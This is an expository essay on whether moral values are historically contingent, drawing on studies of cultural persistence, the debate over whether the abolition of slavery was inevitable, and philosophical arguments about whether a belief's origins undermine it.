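Societies that share a religious past also tend to share a region, a climate and a level of income, so the pattern in values that Inglehart and Baker found might not come from religion at all. To separate the influence of the past from that of present surroundings, researchers first have to decide what counts as surroundings. Fischer (2021) used national wealth, the demands of the climate, the availability of cool water and the burden of parasites to predict individuals' values. But a country's wealth is largely a product of its history, so even this list is not purely environmental.

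Sarah Mathew and Charles Perreault avoided part of the problem by studying societies from before industrial growth. *Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies indicates that social learning is the main mode of human adaptation* (2015) examines Native American tribes in western North America as they were at the time of European contact. The tribes lived in deserts, in forests and on coasts, often in different settings from related tribes. If behaviour depends mainly on surroundings, tribes in similar settings should behave alike whatever their ancestry, but if it depends mainly on inherited tradition, tribes with a common ancestry should behave alike wherever they live.

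Mathew and Perreault found that cultural history typically had a larger effect on behaviour than the environment did, and that behaviour could persist within a line of descent for thousands of years. This is some of the strongest evidence that a society's past continues to shape how its members behave. It fits the iterated-learning models in which each learner has good evidence and the first teacher's influence fades slowly.

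However, the comparison is biased towards ancestry. Language records fairly well which tribes were related, but a few measures of climate and vegetation miss much of what mattered in a particular place. Related tribes also tended to live near one another, so any feature of the environment that the measures missed would look like an effect of ancestry. *Local convergence of behavior across species* (Barsbai, Lukas and Pondorfer, 2021) gives a reason to take this bias seriously. It found that foraging peoples resembled the mammals and birds living in the same places in how they found food, reproduced and organised their groups. The animals did not inherit those habits from human ancestors, so local conditions must have favoured them.

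Each finding could be true of a different kind of behaviour. Local conditions may largely determine how far people travel for food or whether they store it, while tradition may strongly influence whom they are allowed to marry. In the word counts of Alfano and colleagues, cultural region explained more of the variation than the way people made their living for five of the seven cooperative morals. This is only a faint hint that tradition matters more than local conditions for morals, because both factors explained very little of the variation, and regions differ in their environments and in the ethnographers who visited them as well as in their histories.

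### A border through one country

A natural experiment is an event that exposes similar people to different conditions for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied, much as if an experimenter had assigned them by coin toss. The division of Germany after the Second World War looks like an unusually good one, because a nation with one language lived under two political systems for about 45 years and then reunited.

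In *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used surveys from after German reunification that asked whether the state should be responsible for people's financial security, for example in unemployment, illness or old age. East Germans favoured state provision more than West Germans did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in economic circumstances. The difference was especially strong among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was shrinking, and they calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

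Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) objected that East and West Germans had never been alike. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, they used prewar data to show that the areas on either side of the later border already differed. The East had a larger working class, weaker attachment to the churches and more women in paid work. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently, and a non-random group of about a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

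This objection weakens the case that communism alone caused the gap. A difference that predates the regime can't easily explain why the gap is larger among people who spent more of their lives under it. But selective flight might, because the people who fled before 1961 also belonged to the older generations, and their departure changed who was left in those generations. The regime probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

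If Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln are roughly right, the division of Germany, an accident of military and diplomatic history, changed what millions of people thought the state owed them, and the effect began to fade once both halves lived under the same institutions. But these are opinions about matters such as unemployment and pensions, and deeper priorities may converge at a different rate.

### The plough and the Church

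Other researchers have looked for much older causes. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had shaped the roles of men and women. Guiding a plough takes a lot of upper-body strength, whereas both sexes can readily use a hoe. Where people farmed with ploughs, men did more of the field work and women worked more at home, and people came to see this division as natural.

Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) tested the idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They estimated what share of each present-day population descends from people who traditionally used the plough. Descendants of plough users had less equal attitudes to gender, such as thinking that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and fewer of the women worked outside the home. Since societies with unequal attitudes might have been readier to adopt the plough, the researchers also used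 the suitability of the land for different crops. Wheat and barley benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. The relationship held when they used only the differences in plough use that crop suitability predicted.

The study also covered children of immigrants, who grew up in the same country, with the same laws and labour market. Their attitudes and work still varied with their ancestors' farming methods, so their families must have passed on something that no longer had any connection with farming.

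Jonathan Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, proposed a different ancient cause. From late antiquity, the Western Church increasingly restricted marriage between relatives, at times banning it even between distant cousins. Schulz and colleagues argue that this broke up the clans and tight kin networks people had depended on, so they had to deal more with strangers. The study found that populations with longer exposure to the medieval Western Church tended to have weaker kin ties, more individualism, less conformity and more trust in strangers. The pattern appeared between countries, between regions within Europe and among the children of immigrants.

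This account fits well with Fischer and Schwartz's finding that conformity is the value most closely tied to national culture. But places with long exposure to the Church also had much else in common, including particular legal traditions, trading cities and forms of government. Schulz and colleagues' statistical controls can account only for rival explanations that someone has measured.

Even if both explanations are correct, they have very different implications for a rerun of history, because a value can depend on the past without being a matter of luck. If soil and climate determined where people used ploughs, a second run on the same planet would put ploughs in much the same places and produce much the same gender roles. But soil and climate did not require a church to forbid cousin marriage, and other large religions did not forbid it. The Church's marriage rules are therefore a better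 candidate for an accident of history than the plough, and the German border is a better candidate than either.

### Noise that looks like history

Studies that link present attitudes to the distant past can find correlations that are only coincidental. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so two unrelated features that each vary smoothly across a continent will often correlate. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economic historian Morgan Kelly tested how serious this problem is by taking prominent studies of historical persistence and replacing the supposed historical cause with artificial noise that varied smoothly over space. In many cases the noise predicted the modern outcome at least as well as the real historical variable had.

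The arithmetic is the same as in Galton's problem. Suppose a study of 100 places estimates an effect at four times its standard error, which would normally be very strong evidence. If neighbouring places are so alike that the 100 carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the true standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times as large. The estimate is then only 1.8 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

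In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied three simple checks for broad spatial trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results lost statistical significance. Studies with apparently stronger designs did no better than simple regressions.

Defenders of this research can reasonably reply that a broad trend across a continent may itself result from history, since religions and farming methods spread outwards from particular places. Removing the trend can remove part of the real effect along with the noise. Researchers can also compare places on either side of an old border, where most other things are equal, although the German case shows that a border can follow differences that existed before it.

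Studies of immigrants' children compare people who live in the same place, so they are a good answer to the objection that present institutions explain everything. But they still have Kelly's problem, because each person's ancestral plough use or exposure to the Church is measured by country of origin, and neighbouring countries aren't independent observations. A thousand children of immigrants from 40 countries are closer to 40 observations than to a thousand, and perhaps fewer.

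A large historical effect on some values remains plausible, since Mathew and Perreault's study of tribes, the German surveys and the immigrant studies have different weaknesses. Kelly's work casts doubt on the precision of the estimates, and therefore on any confident claim about which ancient event was responsible.

### Shares of different things

None of these methods gives a single percentage for history's contribution. The 2 to 12 percent from Fischer and Schwartz covers all differences between countries, whether they come from history, climate or present income. If history accounted for half of those differences, it would explain 1 to 6 percent of the variation in individuals' value priorities. The same calculation would give a much larger figure for sexual norms, which differ far more between countries.

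These figures can't be meaningfully added or averaged because they measure different things. Mathew and Perreault compared how strongly ancestry and environment influence the behaviour of tribes, so their result is not a share of anyone's values. The German estimate is a length of time. The studies of the plough and the Church each measure how far attitudes shift with one cause, and we can use Kelly's corrections to judge how much to distrust the size of the shift.

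Reruns could also differ by more than the share between countries suggests. Comparing countries can reveal only the effects of history they don't share. If an early event had spread a value to all of them, it would add nothing to the differences between countries, and the value would look like human consensus in the surveys. A rerun without that event might have a different consensus, with just as little variation between its countries.

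## Would slavery have been abolished anyway?

No country's law now allows one person to own another. We therefore can't tell by comparing countries whether people would have come to reject slavery however history had gone, or whether one campaign happened to spread around the world. Historians have argued about this for decades, and abolition has become the main test case for claims that values are contingent.

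Slavery was normal for most of recorded history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown points to ancient Greece and Rome, the trade across the Sahara, and slavery in the Islamic world, South Asia, Korea and China. Roman and medieval lawyers thought slavery went against natural law but accepted it as a human convention. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered. But such challenges concerned particular practices or peoples, and no organised movement set out to end slavery everywhere. Brown mentions some West African princes who traded slaves, were captured and shipped to the Americas themselves, and went back to trading slaves when they got home.

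Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* describes how a small group of London activists began campaigning against the slave trade in the late 1780s. Within a few years, local groups were flooding Parliament with petitions and people were boycotting slave-grown sugar. A backlash against the French Revolution stalled the campaign, but Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire.

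### A quarrel over who was to blame

Brown's book *Moral Capital* (2006) is about why the British abolition movement began when it did. He thinks unease about slavery was already common, but acting on it was rare. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he compares this to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway. If he is right, whether people acted on their values was more contingent than the values themselves. An AI system that learned values from what eighteenth-century Britons bought would have inferred that they didn't mind slavery, but one that learned from what they said when asked might have picked up some misgivings.

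The earliest sustained opposition came from the Quakers, a Protestant group with no priesthood that could silence dissenters. By the 1680s, some Quakers were arguing that slavery conflicted with their pacifism and their commitment to simple living. In the 1760s and 1770s, worried that they were becoming like everyone else, they made refusing to own slaves a condition of membership. It helped that many of them lived in places like Pennsylvania, where slavery existed but the economy didn't depend on it. In Barbados, where the economy did depend on slavery, Quaker dissent quickly died out. Even then, the Quakers were mostly concerned with their own members' conduct, and when American Quakers asked wealthy London Quakers to lobby Parliament, the Londoners refused.

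Brown argues that the American Revolution turned this private scruple into a public issue. Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution, so the colonists couldn't appeal to their rights as Britons and appealed to natural rights instead. Quaker campaigners, above all Anthony Benezet, asked why enslaved Africans didn't have natural rights too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side proposed to free anyone, but their accusations led people to see slavery as a choice that someone could be blamed for, which made opposing it a sign of virtue.

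After Britain lost the American War of Independence, its elite spent a few years wondering what had gone wrong with the empire. Several groups found that attacking the slave trade served their other aims. Wyman-McCarthy mentions Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted a firmer group identity. Signing a petition against the trade also required little sacrifice from most people in Britain, since hardly anyone there owned slaves.

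Brown thinks that without the Revolution, the British Empire would have kept up a "conspiracy of silence" about slavery, because everyone except the enslaved benefited from it. American planters would also have remained in the empire, where any interference from London would have alarmed them. This is plausible given how the colonists reacted to the Tea Act, even though it lowered the duty on tea.

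### The moment or the people

The philosopher William MacAskill brought this argument to a wider audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his book on how people today could affect the distant future. He asks whether abolition was like electricity, which societies were almost bound to use once they had the idea, or like neckties, which spread almost everywhere but could easily not have. He takes the necktie view seriously enough to conclude that the modern world could have had widespread legal slavery. In his account, British society in the late eighteenth century could have settled into any of several stable states. He gives much of the credit for abolition to a few Quakers, especially Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados and staged theatrical protests against Quaker slaveholders.

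Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses how contingent the moment was, while MacAskill stresses how contingent the activists' choices were. If the moment was decisive, Britain would probably have had no abolition movement had it kept its American colonies, whoever was alive at the time. If the activists were decisive, removing a few of them would have been enough to prevent it.

Brown is somewhere in between. He considers Thomas Clarkson, who took up the cause in his early twenties and made it his life's work, the most important person in the English movement. But he thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. Philosophers also disagree about how much individuals matter. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (2022), contrast Robert Baker, who considers dissidents essential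 to any moral revolution, with Philip Kitcher, who doubts that individual moral insight did much to end slavery. Someone can doubt the role of individuals without thinking the outcome was inevitable, and Kitcher writes that some moral revolutions "could also easily have gone otherwise".

### Was slavery already dying?

The classic argument that abolition was inevitable is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining support. On this view, slavery would probably have ended in any history with an industrial revolution.

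The historian Seymour Drescher disputed the claim about profits in *Econocide* (1977), arguing that Britain damaged its own economy by abolishing the slave trade. The trade was flourishing when the campaign against it began, and in the years before abolition British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. MacAskill collects other figures that support his view. The price of sugar in Britain rose by about half after emancipation. The government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, equal to 40 percent of its annual spending. Britain's campaign to suppress other countries' slave trades cost almost 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

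This is strong evidence against the idea that abolition only ended an industry that was already dying, but it doesn't refute every economic explanation. A policy can hurt a national economy and still benefit some people in it, and Brown accepts that slavery had become less profitable in some colonies, such as Barbados. Wyman-McCarthy notes that the other half of Williams's thesis, about free-market ideology, has held up better. People who believed that free labour was more productive could have opposed slavery for that reason even if they were wrong, and Brown thinks they largely were.

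Brown also offers a more political version, though he doesn't really believe it. Economic growth created a middle class rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves, and many of its members resented those who did. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise, and the next Parliament voted for emancipation. Since many countries widened the franchise as they industrialised, this mechanism could operate in many reruns of history. The obvious counterexample is the United States, which was democratic for white men while it still had slavery.

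We also can't infer from Drescher's figures what would have happened to slavery in 1950. Machines might eventually have made much of the work unnecessary. MacAskill replies that mechanical harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, and that slaves have also worked as servants, craftsmen and officials. Brown adds that people have also been enslaved as soldiers and for sex. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, so forced labour can clearly be useful in an industrial economy. But that system lasted only a few years, during a war, so it is poor evidence that slavery could have coexisted with modern industry for centuries.

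### Other ways it could have ended

The case for inevitability can rest on moral ideas instead of economics. The historian David Eltis argues that once people in north-western Europe accepted that everyone had a right not to be coerced, consistency pushed them towards opposing slavery. Brown objects that the idea of natural rights had been around for centuries without having this effect. That is a fair objection to the view that the idea was enough by itself, but eighteenth-century thinkers did add something, and Brown now says he was too sceptical about their contribution when he wrote his book. He gives more weight to legal attacks on the old theory that slavery was a merciful alternative to killing prisoners of war, and to a new respect for strong feelings, which made it more acceptable to be moved by other people's suffering.

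The 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested a broader version, in which people care more about harm and fairness as their societies become richer and better educated. Brown rejects this outright, citing the wealth of ancient Rome and of the slave-trading powers of eighteenth-century Europe. Those societies weren't industrial, so they are weak evidence against a theory about industrial wealth. His examples of Britain, France and Germany at the height of their empires are better. He also suspects that the theory gets some of the causes backwards. The campaign against whipping slaves helped turn people against flogging in the Royal Navy, and the movement for women's rights grew partly out of antislavery. If so, we can't treat today's concern about cruelty and equality as independent evidence that abolition would have happened anyway, because abolition helped to produce that concern.

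Enslaved people were also trying to free themselves. MacAskill treats this mostly as background in his book because he is looking for the surprising part of the story, and, as Brown puts it, "The causes of slave resistance do not seem particularly mysterious." Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill's account gives too much credit to moral entrepreneurs and too little to revolution, war and the compensation paid to slaveholders. The book never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln.

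Schliesser's objection matters here because if something is unmysterious, we should expect it to happen again if history were rerun. Enslaved people would resist in every history that had slavery, but their success would vary. Brown describes the terror that slaveholders used to prevent revolts, and he thinks the success of the Haitian Revolution, which began in 1791, depended on unusual circumstances. Revolts could also help end slavery without succeeding. A rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince members of Parliament that slavery was endangering the colonies.

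Independent movements in other countries would be the best evidence that abolition was likely, but the movements we know of are hard to separate from one another. France had its own critics of slavery, including Montesquieu and Condorcet, but the founder of its main abolitionist society got the idea on a visit to London, where he met Clarkson. France abolished slavery in 1794, three years after the uprising in Haiti began, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. Brown thinks Massachusetts might well have outlawed slavery by itself. Methodist missionaries were also turning against planters who kept them from preaching to slaves, and Brown says this might have become another route to abolition if there had been no Quakers. In West Africa, Islamic revival movements tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, but they did not object to slavery as such.

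These possibilities make a stronger argument together than any does alone, because abolition needed only one route to work eventually. If there were four independent routes, each with a 40 percent chance of succeeding by now, the chance that at least one would have succeeded is 1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 87 percent. But it is doubtful that the routes were independent. The French critics, the Massachusetts reformers, the Methodists and the Haitian rebels all belonged to the same Atlantic world in the same few decades, and an event that stopped one of them might have stopped others.

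### Whether, when and where

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether slavery would have been abolished at all, when, and whether abolition would have spread worldwide.

80,000 Hours argues that if abolition had been inevitable, lasting campaigns against slavery should have arisen more than once. The lack of a second campaign is weaker evidence than it looks, because once Britain had started spreading abolition, nobody could observe whether another society would have got there independently. We also can't infer much about modern conditions from the long earlier period without a movement. Suppose the chance of a lasting movement was one in 40 every century, which matches one movement in about 4,000 years. Then, if the British movement had never started, there would be a 94 percent chance that no other had started by now. If conditions after the 1780s raised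 the chance to one in two per century, that figure would fall to 19 percent, and the single case we have is compatible with either rate.

Brown's claim is narrower than readers of MacAskill might assume. He thinks it was unlikely that an antislavery movement would appear at all. Once it existed, a law against slavery or the slave trade became far more likely, because each generation took up the fight again. The campaigners lost repeatedly but were still there when politics shifted for unrelated reasons, as it did after the prime minister William Pitt died in 1806. The ministry that followed lasted only about a year, but it ended the slave trade in that time. If a lobby has a 5 percent chance of such an opening each year, it has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one in fifty years.

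The date of abolition depended much more on luck. The historian Michael Taylor argues that emancipation could have come decades later than 1833, and in 1824 the leading abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been satisfied with success within seventy years. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. For the people who would have lived and died as slaves in the meantime, when abolition came mattered about as much as whether it came at all.

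Worldwide abolition probably depended most on the particular history we had. After 1815 Britain was the strongest power in the world, and it used treaties, bribes and its navy to stop other countries' slave trades. Brown even says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an exception, because its people overthrew slavery before Britain had abolished even the slave trade. But he is right about the general pattern, so the present agreement among nearly 200 countries is closer to one event than to 200 separate ones. Even with British pressure, Ethiopia abolished slavery only in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1980. If the leading naval power had kept its slaves, slavery might easily have ended up banned in some regions and legal in others.

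### How far to trust these judgments

Nobody can check whether slavery would have been abolished in a different history, so it helps to know how experts judge such questions. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. A covering law is a general rule, such as "industrial economies abandon forced labour", meant to explain a whole class of events. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out differently.

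Spending more time on what-ifs may help, but it can also mislead. In Tetlock and Lebow's experiments, many experts surprised themselves when encouraged to think through particular scenarios. But the more effort experts put into imagining alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

This could happen with abolition. Suppose someone puts the chance that slavery would still be widespread and legal today at 20 percent. A friend then asks about five separate ways it could have survived: Britain keeps its American colonies, Clarkson dies young, the ministry of 1806 never forms, the planters buy more seats in Parliament, or Napoleon wins. The person gives each about 10 percent. If the scenarios don't overlap, the total is now 50 percent, although the person has learned nothing new. Conversely, in the calculation above, people may overestimate the chance of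 each of the four routes to abolition, and so end up too confident that slavery was doomed.

Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why the actual outcome happened and how it might not have, then balancing the two answers. Few people in the abolition debate do this explicitly. Brown comes fairly close, since he has spent years on the subject and has revised his view of Enlightenment ideas, but his answers still vary with the question. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes leading to abolition were "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he said only that abolition in the Americas and today's global consensus weren't a natural part of modernisation, and declined to call them unlikely. Both statements can be true, but quoting only one would give a misleading picture of how contingent he thinks abolition was.

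Some people have tried to estimate how values in general would turn out if history were rerun. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* (Aldred, 2022) asked readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90 percent of people die and technology later recovers fully, and to estimate how many would end up with worse, similar or better values than before the collapse. One reader answered 50 worse, 20 similar and 30 better. Another answered 69 worse, 30 similar and 1 better.

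These are guesses rather than estimates. They also concern recovery, where survivors would remember the old values, and one reader thought that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99 percent of people died. In a fresh start, nobody would have those memories. Aldred let readers decide which values to count, but gave democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as examples of good ones. People raised in one of the other worlds would presumably have written a different list, and might have counted our world among those with worse values.

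## Does it count against a value that history could have produced another?

Someone who accepts that slavery might easily have survived may start to wonder about their own conviction that it is wrong. They hold that conviction because of their upbringing and culture, and a different history would have given them a different one. So it seems they have less reason to trust it. Historians and psychologists can investigate where a value came from, but they can't settle whether its origin is a reason to doubt it.

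### Oxford or Harvard

The best-known version of this worry comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", from statements true because of how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who studied at Harvard, where W. V. O. Quine attacked it, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. He seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no evidence that it was right.

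Cohen had the same worry about his politics. He was a radical egalitarian from the working-class Jewish part of Montreal, and he thought he might have held milder views if he had grown up in the upper-middle-class Jewish part.

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot quotes the argument that Cohen built from such cases. It is irrational to believe one thing over a rival if you know you have no good reason to. You have no good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival. But many people can easily come to see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, not because their grounds are better. So their belief is irrational. Cohen wasn't sure that the argument was sound, but he couldn't find a mistake in it.

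Boot thinks the mistake is in the claim about upbringing, which confuses what started a belief with what sustains it now. Cohen had studied the articles for and against Quine and concluded that Quine was wrong. If he had found Quine convincing, he could have changed his mind, as Kant did after reading Hume. This is a good answer to the charge that people like Cohen have no reasons for their beliefs. But the Harvard students had studied the arguments too, and both groups still mostly agreed with their teachers. Boot accepts that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect, as well as their initial beliefs.

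### When to lose confidence

Another response is to accept the role of luck. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that people whose upbringing inclined them towards a well-supported belief can count themselves lucky. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that this would excuse too much. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine can't dismiss the news by saying they were lucky to hear the truth. But irrelevant factors influence every belief, so if that were always a reason for doubt, nobody could be confident of anything.

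Vavova uses a thought experiment to separate the two kinds of case. A participant watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leaves convinced that it works. She then learns that for half the participants, hidden cues in the video had primed them to read the data in a particular way. She can't find out which half she was in. It would be absurd for her to reason that pet therapy works, that she believes it does, and that she must therefore have been in the unprimed half. The experimenter could also have been primed at some point, but she has no evidence that she was, so she needn't worry.

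Under Vavova's test, people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. Cohen's belief in the analytic-synthetic distinction fails this test, because he thought Harvard was as good at training philosophers as Oxford, where he learned it. If there is a fact about the distinction, one of the schools was teaching its students the wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He could have kept his view if he had known that Quine was extremely charismatic and the Oxford philosophers were dull, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher whether or not he was right.

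This test gives different results for different values. In a rerun of history where slavery survived, many of the people judging it would have profited from it, and few would have listened to enslaved people as equals. We can distrust their judgment for these reasons without assuming that slavery is wrong. Societies that put family above the wider group are not obviously worse placed to judge than those that do the reverse. So people should be more troubled to learn that history could have reversed their ranking of family and group than to learn that it could have led them to accept slavery.

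The test also requires evidence, not just the possibility, that another history would have produced a different value. Macy and colleagues supplied such evidence for new political issues, but there is much less for a value such as benevolence, which ranks near the top in most nations.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that a belief's origin raises any problem beyond the familiar one that intelligent people disagree. This matters for reruns of history because the people who would disagree with us don't exist. White considers a version of Cohen's case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White accepts that Cohen should still worry, but argues that this worry is also about disagreement. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, no one would dissent, but people's beliefs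 would be just as suspect. She seems right, and if so, a lack of opponents today is not enough to show that a value is sound.

White also warns against asking people to prove their own reliability before they believe anything, since hardly any belief would meet that standard. Vavova agrees, which is why her test requires people to doubt a belief only if they have a positive reason to. But this makes the test inconclusive for very basic beliefs, because someone who sets aside all their moral views has nothing left with which to judge whether their moral upbringing was a good one. The test is more useful for examining one rule at a time than a whole morality.

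Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, also describes intermediate "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief gives people cause for worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Many moral convictions are probably gray cases. A sensible response would be to keep the conviction for now and look harder at the arguments against it.

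### If there are moral facts

Cohen's two schools couldn't both be right if there was a fact of the matter. Moral realists think ethics has such facts and that they don't depend on what anyone thinks, so they see contingency mainly as a threat to moral knowledge.

The philosopher Sharon Street framed this threat as a dilemma in 2006. Evolution has strongly influenced human moral beliefs, and this influence was either connected to the moral facts or not. If it wasn't, it would take remarkable luck for our beliefs to be correct, because natural selection favours whatever helps people reproduce. If it was, our ancestors must have evolved an ability to detect moral facts. Street thinks biologists have a better explanation, which is that moral feelings led people to act in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the feelings were accurate.

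In *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, Leffler (2023) extends the dilemma from evolution to culture and psychology. Moral views have changed a great deal over time, so social forces and individual psychology probably explain more about present values than evolution does. If those forces are unconnected to the moral facts, they have almost certainly led people away from those facts. If they are connected, realists need to explain the connection, and Leffler argues that their explanations will be worse than ordinary scientific ones.

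Leffler calls an influence contingent if it doesn't reliably lead people towards moral truth, which is a separate question from whether history could have gone another way. If the plough produced unequal attitudes to gender, for example, those attitudes may have been close to inevitable, but they would still be contingent in Leffler's sense, because farming methods have nothing to do with what men and women deserve. For a realist, then, whether a value was inevitable matters less than whether the process behind it reliably led people towards moral truth.

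The argument applies only to the kind of realism on which moral facts cause nothing and people know them through intuition. Other realists think that moral facts have effects, and might say that slavery ended partly because it was bad, for example because its cruelty drove people to resist it. If so, moral facts can help correct moral errors over time. Leffler's conclusion that the first kind of realism is false also needs the premise that people would know the moral facts if there were any. A realist could instead accept that humans are largely ignorant about morality. Contingency is therefore a better argument against claims to moral knowledge than against the existence of moral facts.

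A simple calculation shows how contingency and reliability combine. Suppose a moral question has two answers, equally likely to be right before we look at any history. Ten independent reruns of history each settle on an answer, and we have no reason to think our own history is more likely than the others to reach the right one.

| Reruns that share our answer, including ours | Chance we are right if each rerun has a 50 percent chance of finding the truth | Chance we are right if each has a 60 percent chance |
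|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 50 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 of 10 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 8 of 10 | 50 percent | 92 percent |
| 10 of 10 | 50 percent | 98 percent |

If history has no tendency towards the truth, even unanimous agreement among the reruns is no evidence for their answer. With only a slight tendency towards the truth, agreement quickly becomes strong evidence. If history tended slightly towards error, agreement would count against the answer.

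### If values depend on the people who hold them

Subjectivists think that what is good depends on people's own attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better for you than another if and only if you prefer it. There is then no further fact about what is better for you that your upbringing could have made you miss. On this view, a love of liberty that began by accident is still yours, and learning that you could have grown up without it is no reason to give it up, just as learning that you could have grown up speaking another language is no reason to stop speaking your own.

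The problem for subjectivists is that another history's values would be just as correct for the people who held them. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) argues that if subjectivism is true, the gap between what morality requires and what people already want is smaller, but there is less reason to expect different people to end up wanting the same things. The phrase "human values" may then have no single meaning. It could mean the values of people alive now, or only the values common to every history humans could have had, which might be very few. A designer who asks an AI system to learn human values would have to choose between these.

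Origins can still matter to a subjectivist, because a value may fail by its holder's own standards. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?* discusses the view that being gay is wrong because it is unnatural. Homosexual behaviour is common in other animals, so the claim that it is unnatural is false on any ordinary meaning of "natural". The principle that unnatural things are wrong would also make it wrong to use anaesthetic at the dentist. If someone's culture gave them a value through a false belief, they have reason to reconsider that value whether or not there are independent moral facts.

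### Histories that support a belief

Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, argues that a genealogy, meaning a social history of a belief or value, can support it as well as cast doubt on it. He compares this with the germ theory of disease, a recent idea that came out of a messy social process and that most people in history would have found bizarre. We still trust it, because a large network of researchers who check one another's work seems likely to discover truths. Smyth thinks that concern for people at the bottom of social hierarchies is equally recent and strange by historical standards, and that its history might support it in a similar way.

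To judge this, we need to know what actually caused people to adopt the value. Smyth cites the historian Hans Joas, who points out that Sweden had abolished torture by 1734 and Prussia by 1740. Histories of torture often credit its abolition to Cesare Beccaria's book, which was published in 1764. A philosopher who assumed that Beccaria's arguments had persuaded Europe would conclude that reasoning produced a change that had in fact begun decades before the book.

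We also need some idea of which conditions improve moral judgment. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, suggest that people judge more reliably when they have accurate information, hear opposing views, know how norms have changed before, and have ways to counter predictable biases. They pay particular attention to how inequality distorts judgment. One of their examples is a letter, quoted by Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution. She writes as a caring grandmother, then approves of the execution of tax protesters from a nearby village as a fine example to others. Inequality can also produce misleading evidence that seems to justify it. If a society bars women from education, few women can show what they would do with it, and their supposed inferiority will seem obvious.

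These conditions could provide the independent check that Vavova's test requires, but some are more independent than others. People who disagree about morality can still agree that accurate information helps, but they may not all accept equality as a condition of good judgment. Someone from an aristocratic tradition might reply that judging well takes leisure and breeding, which only a few can have. Buchanan and Powell accept some circularity here, since they think people can best judge human rights in societies that already respect those rights to some degree. This circularity makes their view less persuasive to anyone who doesn't already share it, though it doesn't make the view wrong.

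### Is the liberal trend evidence of moral truth?

Societies have moved towards a broadly liberal morality, with less slavery, less sexism and more democracy. In 2016 the philosopher Michael Huemer defended moral realism by arguing that the best explanation for this trend is that people have gradually come to know moral facts. Jeroen Hopster replied that theories that don't assume moral facts can explain the trend just as well. Smyth faults both for not consulting the social historians who have studied these changes most closely.

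The trend is real but easy to overstate. According to the Blog of the APA, support for emancipative values, such as free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance, has risen over about 40 years in nearly every country in the World Values Survey. Countries' values have still moved further apart, because this support has risen at very different rates. In a 2020 Pew study, 94 percent of people in Sweden but only 7 percent in Nigeria said that society should accept homosexuality. Huemer's argument can therefore rely on countries' values changing in the same direction, but not yet on countries arriving at the same values.

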